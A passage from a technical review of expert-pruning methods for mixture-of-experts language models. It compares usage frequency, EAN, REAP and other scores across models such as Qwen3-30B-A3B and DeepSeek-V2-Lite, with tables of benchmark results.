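The main weakness of frequency seems to be that it ignores output size. EAN, which measures total influence, did far better than frequency on coding in every model. In Qwen3-Coder-480B, multiplying usage by output length, as EAN does, raised the score by 57 points, while moving from EAN to REAP added four more. On a harder test of fixing bugs in real software, EAN did slightly better than REAP in that model (53.6% against 52.2%), and frequency scored zero. REAP's advantage therefore does not show that effect per use matters more than total influence.

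Super Experts could explain the sudden collapses, though Lasby and colleagues did not test this. Their enormous outputs give them high EAN and REAP scores, but pruning by usage can delete them, as it did in Ali and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Frequency also did badly in Tseng and colleagues' tests of HOPE, where it finished last of five methods in 43 of 54 conditions.

### Where usage does well

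Results in two papers from the second half of 2026 are more favourable to frequency. Wang and colleagues included random deletion in their comparison, so we can see whether frequency contains any useful information. The table gives average scores after half the experts were deleted, without retraining.

| Model and tests | Intact | Random | Frequency | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, general | 59.3 | 27.6 | 29.7 | 37.7 |
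| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 28.5 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general | 77.3 | 48.2 | 29.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics | 79.9 | 10.9 | 53.0 | 57.3 |

On mathematics, choosing experts by frequency worked much better than choosing them at random in both models, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite it also beat REAP. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the choice of experts makes little difference. Even with only a quarter of its experts deleted, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the three audited models, scored 24.9 on mathematics when those experts were chosen by frequency and 7.4 when they were chosen at random.

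On the general tests, selection frequency barely beat chance in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and did much worse than chance in Qwen3-30B-A3B. One likely reason is the text used to count selections. Wang and colleagues used mathematics problems for the mathematics tests, but they used 32 samples of web text for the general tests, which include school subjects and questions in Chinese. An expert needed for those questions may rarely run on English web pages. The choice of text cannot be the whole explanation, because frequency also did worse than chance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday English.

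Lasby and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the text. When they computed scores on web text instead of code, the pruned models' coding ability collapsed, and several could not produce coherent output. Usage therefore predicts influence best on the kind of input used to measure it.

Wang and colleagues also used frequency as one ingredient of a better method. Their PEEP chooses a set of experts whose average outputs can reproduce those of the deleted ones. It tries to minimise

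error = Σ w_i |μ_i − μ̂_i|², summed over all experts,

where μ_i is expert i's average output and μ̂_i is the closest vector that a combination of the kept experts' average outputs can produce. The weight w_i is the expert's frequency, so failing to reproduce a rarely used expert costs little.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, adding the frequency weight to PEEP raised the average over all tests from 70.0 to 75.0 with a quarter of the experts deleted, and from 46.1 to 57.1 with half deleted. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it made almost no difference (43.6 to 42.9, and 29.8 to 30.5). Weighting by an expert's mean gate weight per use did worse than weighting by frequency in three of these four conditions. This is what one would expect if the damage from pruning depends on an expert's total influence, and usage is one factor in that influence.

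The other favourable result comes from *Unlocking Every Expert in Domain-Specific Training* (Li and Liu, 2026). Its method, UMoE, deletes the half of a model's experts that score lowest on a subject, replaces each with a slightly altered copy of a kept expert, and then trains the model on that subject.

They tried three scores for the first step in Qwen3-30B-A3B and averaged the results on six sets of competition mathematics problems:

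| Score used to choose experts | Average after training | Gain over training without UMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Output length per use | 40.39 | +2.54 |
| Frequency | 42.63 | +4.78 |
| REAP | 43.01 | +5.16 |

Frequency came within 0.4 points of REAP. The score Li and Liu call "EAN mean" averages the length of an expert's output over the tokens where the expert runs. Jaiswal and colleagues defined EAN as a total, so Li and Liu's result is not evidence against that total.

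The experiment measures which experts make good starting points for training, not how much each one influences the original model. It also lacks a control that chooses experts at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing well and how much from the copying and retraining.

### Rarely used experts that matter, and busy ones that don't

If usage were a reliable guide, deleting the least used experts should be nearly free. He and colleagues deleted the least used quarter in each layer of two models, and the average score on seven sets of mathematics problems fell considerably:

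| Model | All experts | Most used 75% | Most used 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.9 | 64.5 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 79.7 | 69.4 | 60.4 |

A difference in testing may explain part of the second model's drop. Just running five experts per token instead of six lowered the intact model's GSM8K score from 82.6% to 57.9%, while no other test score fell by more than about six points. Without GSM8K, deleting the least used quarter of experts lowers the average from 79.3 to 72.8.

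He and colleagues conclude that rarely used experts contain indispensable knowledge. Their experiment shows that these experts matter as a group, but each one might still have only a small effect per use, because many small contributions would also add up. They also did not delete an equal number of random or heavily used experts for comparison, and doing so might have caused far more damage. The result rules out that the least used quarter of experts is useless, but usage could still be a reasonable way to rank experts by influence.

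Unlike Su and colleagues, they use the term "super experts" for the ones that run most often.

Li and Liu found the opposite case, experts that run often but matter little, in ordinary fine-tuning without UMoE. The half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts with the lowest REAP scores on mathematics before training received 25.7% of all selections on mathematical text, and this share rose to 41.6% after training. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the trained model's experts, the average score fell only from 37.85 to 37.73.

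They say the deleted half of the experts received about 40% of the selections. That figure is for the half they chose to track, which they picked before training, whereas they picked the half to delete after training. The two halves probably overlap, but the usage of the deleted experts is unknown.

Even so, deleting half of a layer's experts barely lowered the score, though they are very unlikely to have been idle in a model whose selections had become more even. They were probably redundant, since after ordinary fine-tuning the remaining experts seem to perform about as well. In the model trained with UMoE, the same deletion lowered the score from 43.01 to 38.01. Training can therefore change how well usage predicts the effect of deleting experts, even in models with the same architecture.

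### Why a good pruning score need not identify influence

Pruning tests only whether a score separates the experts to keep from the experts to remove. If an engineer keeps 64 of 128 experts, the result is the same whether the score ranks the most influential expert first or sixty-fourth. A score can therefore work very well for pruning without helping to identify which expert dominates.

The damage also depends on which expert takes over, so a high-scoring expert with a close substitute may be safe to delete.

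An expert's importance also changes as other experts are removed. Jaiswal and colleagues used EAN to delete half the experts in the base version of Mixtral in two ways, both without retraining. When they computed the scores once and deleted all the chosen experts together, perplexity rose from 7.44 to 14.74. When they deleted one expert per layer at a time and recomputed the scores after each round, it rose only to 10.44. The two procedures chose quite different experts, so an expert's score in the intact model was a poor guide to its importance after others had been deleted.

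Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give a related reason to judge experts as a set. Two experts with high scores may make overlapping contributions, while one with a low score may add something that none of the others can. Suppose A and B each add nearly the same vector of length 10, and C adds a different one of length 4. Pruning by size would delete C, but deleting B may do less damage because A can compensate for its removal.

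Testing every set would avoid this problem, but it quickly becomes impossible as the number of experts grows. There are 70 ways to keep four of Mixtral's eight experts in a layer, and about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to keep 64 of Qwen3's 128. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues instead give every expert an adjustable number between 0 and 1, find the values that best reproduce the layer's original output, and keep the experts with the highest values. They show that ranking experts by fixed scores can be seen as a first approximation to this search that ignores how each expert's value depends on the others.

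One version of the method also corrects for usage. It gives each token the weight

w(x) = Σ 1/n_e, summed over the experts e that run on it,

where n_e is the number of tokens on which expert e runs. A token that uses rare experts therefore counts for more, so common experts don't decide the result merely by running often.

In the most severe pruning tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. Better selection accounts for only part of that gain, because a second step adjusts the kept experts' weights to make up for the missing ones. This adjustment also makes the pruning results a less direct measure of influence, since they also reflect how well the model can recover from losing experts.

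### An earlier case with network structure

Other easily observed properties besides usage can also mislead. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) studied small networks made of two densely connected halves that had to exchange information to solve a task. They varied the number of connections between the halves to see when each half would take on its own part of the work.

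The study measured specialisation in three ways, using weight masking, retraining and correlations, because researchers do not agree on how to define it. The results broadly agreed. The network's two halves specialised only when there were extremely few connections between them. With even a moderate number, both halves became involved in both parts of the task, although the wiring diagram still showed two separate modules.
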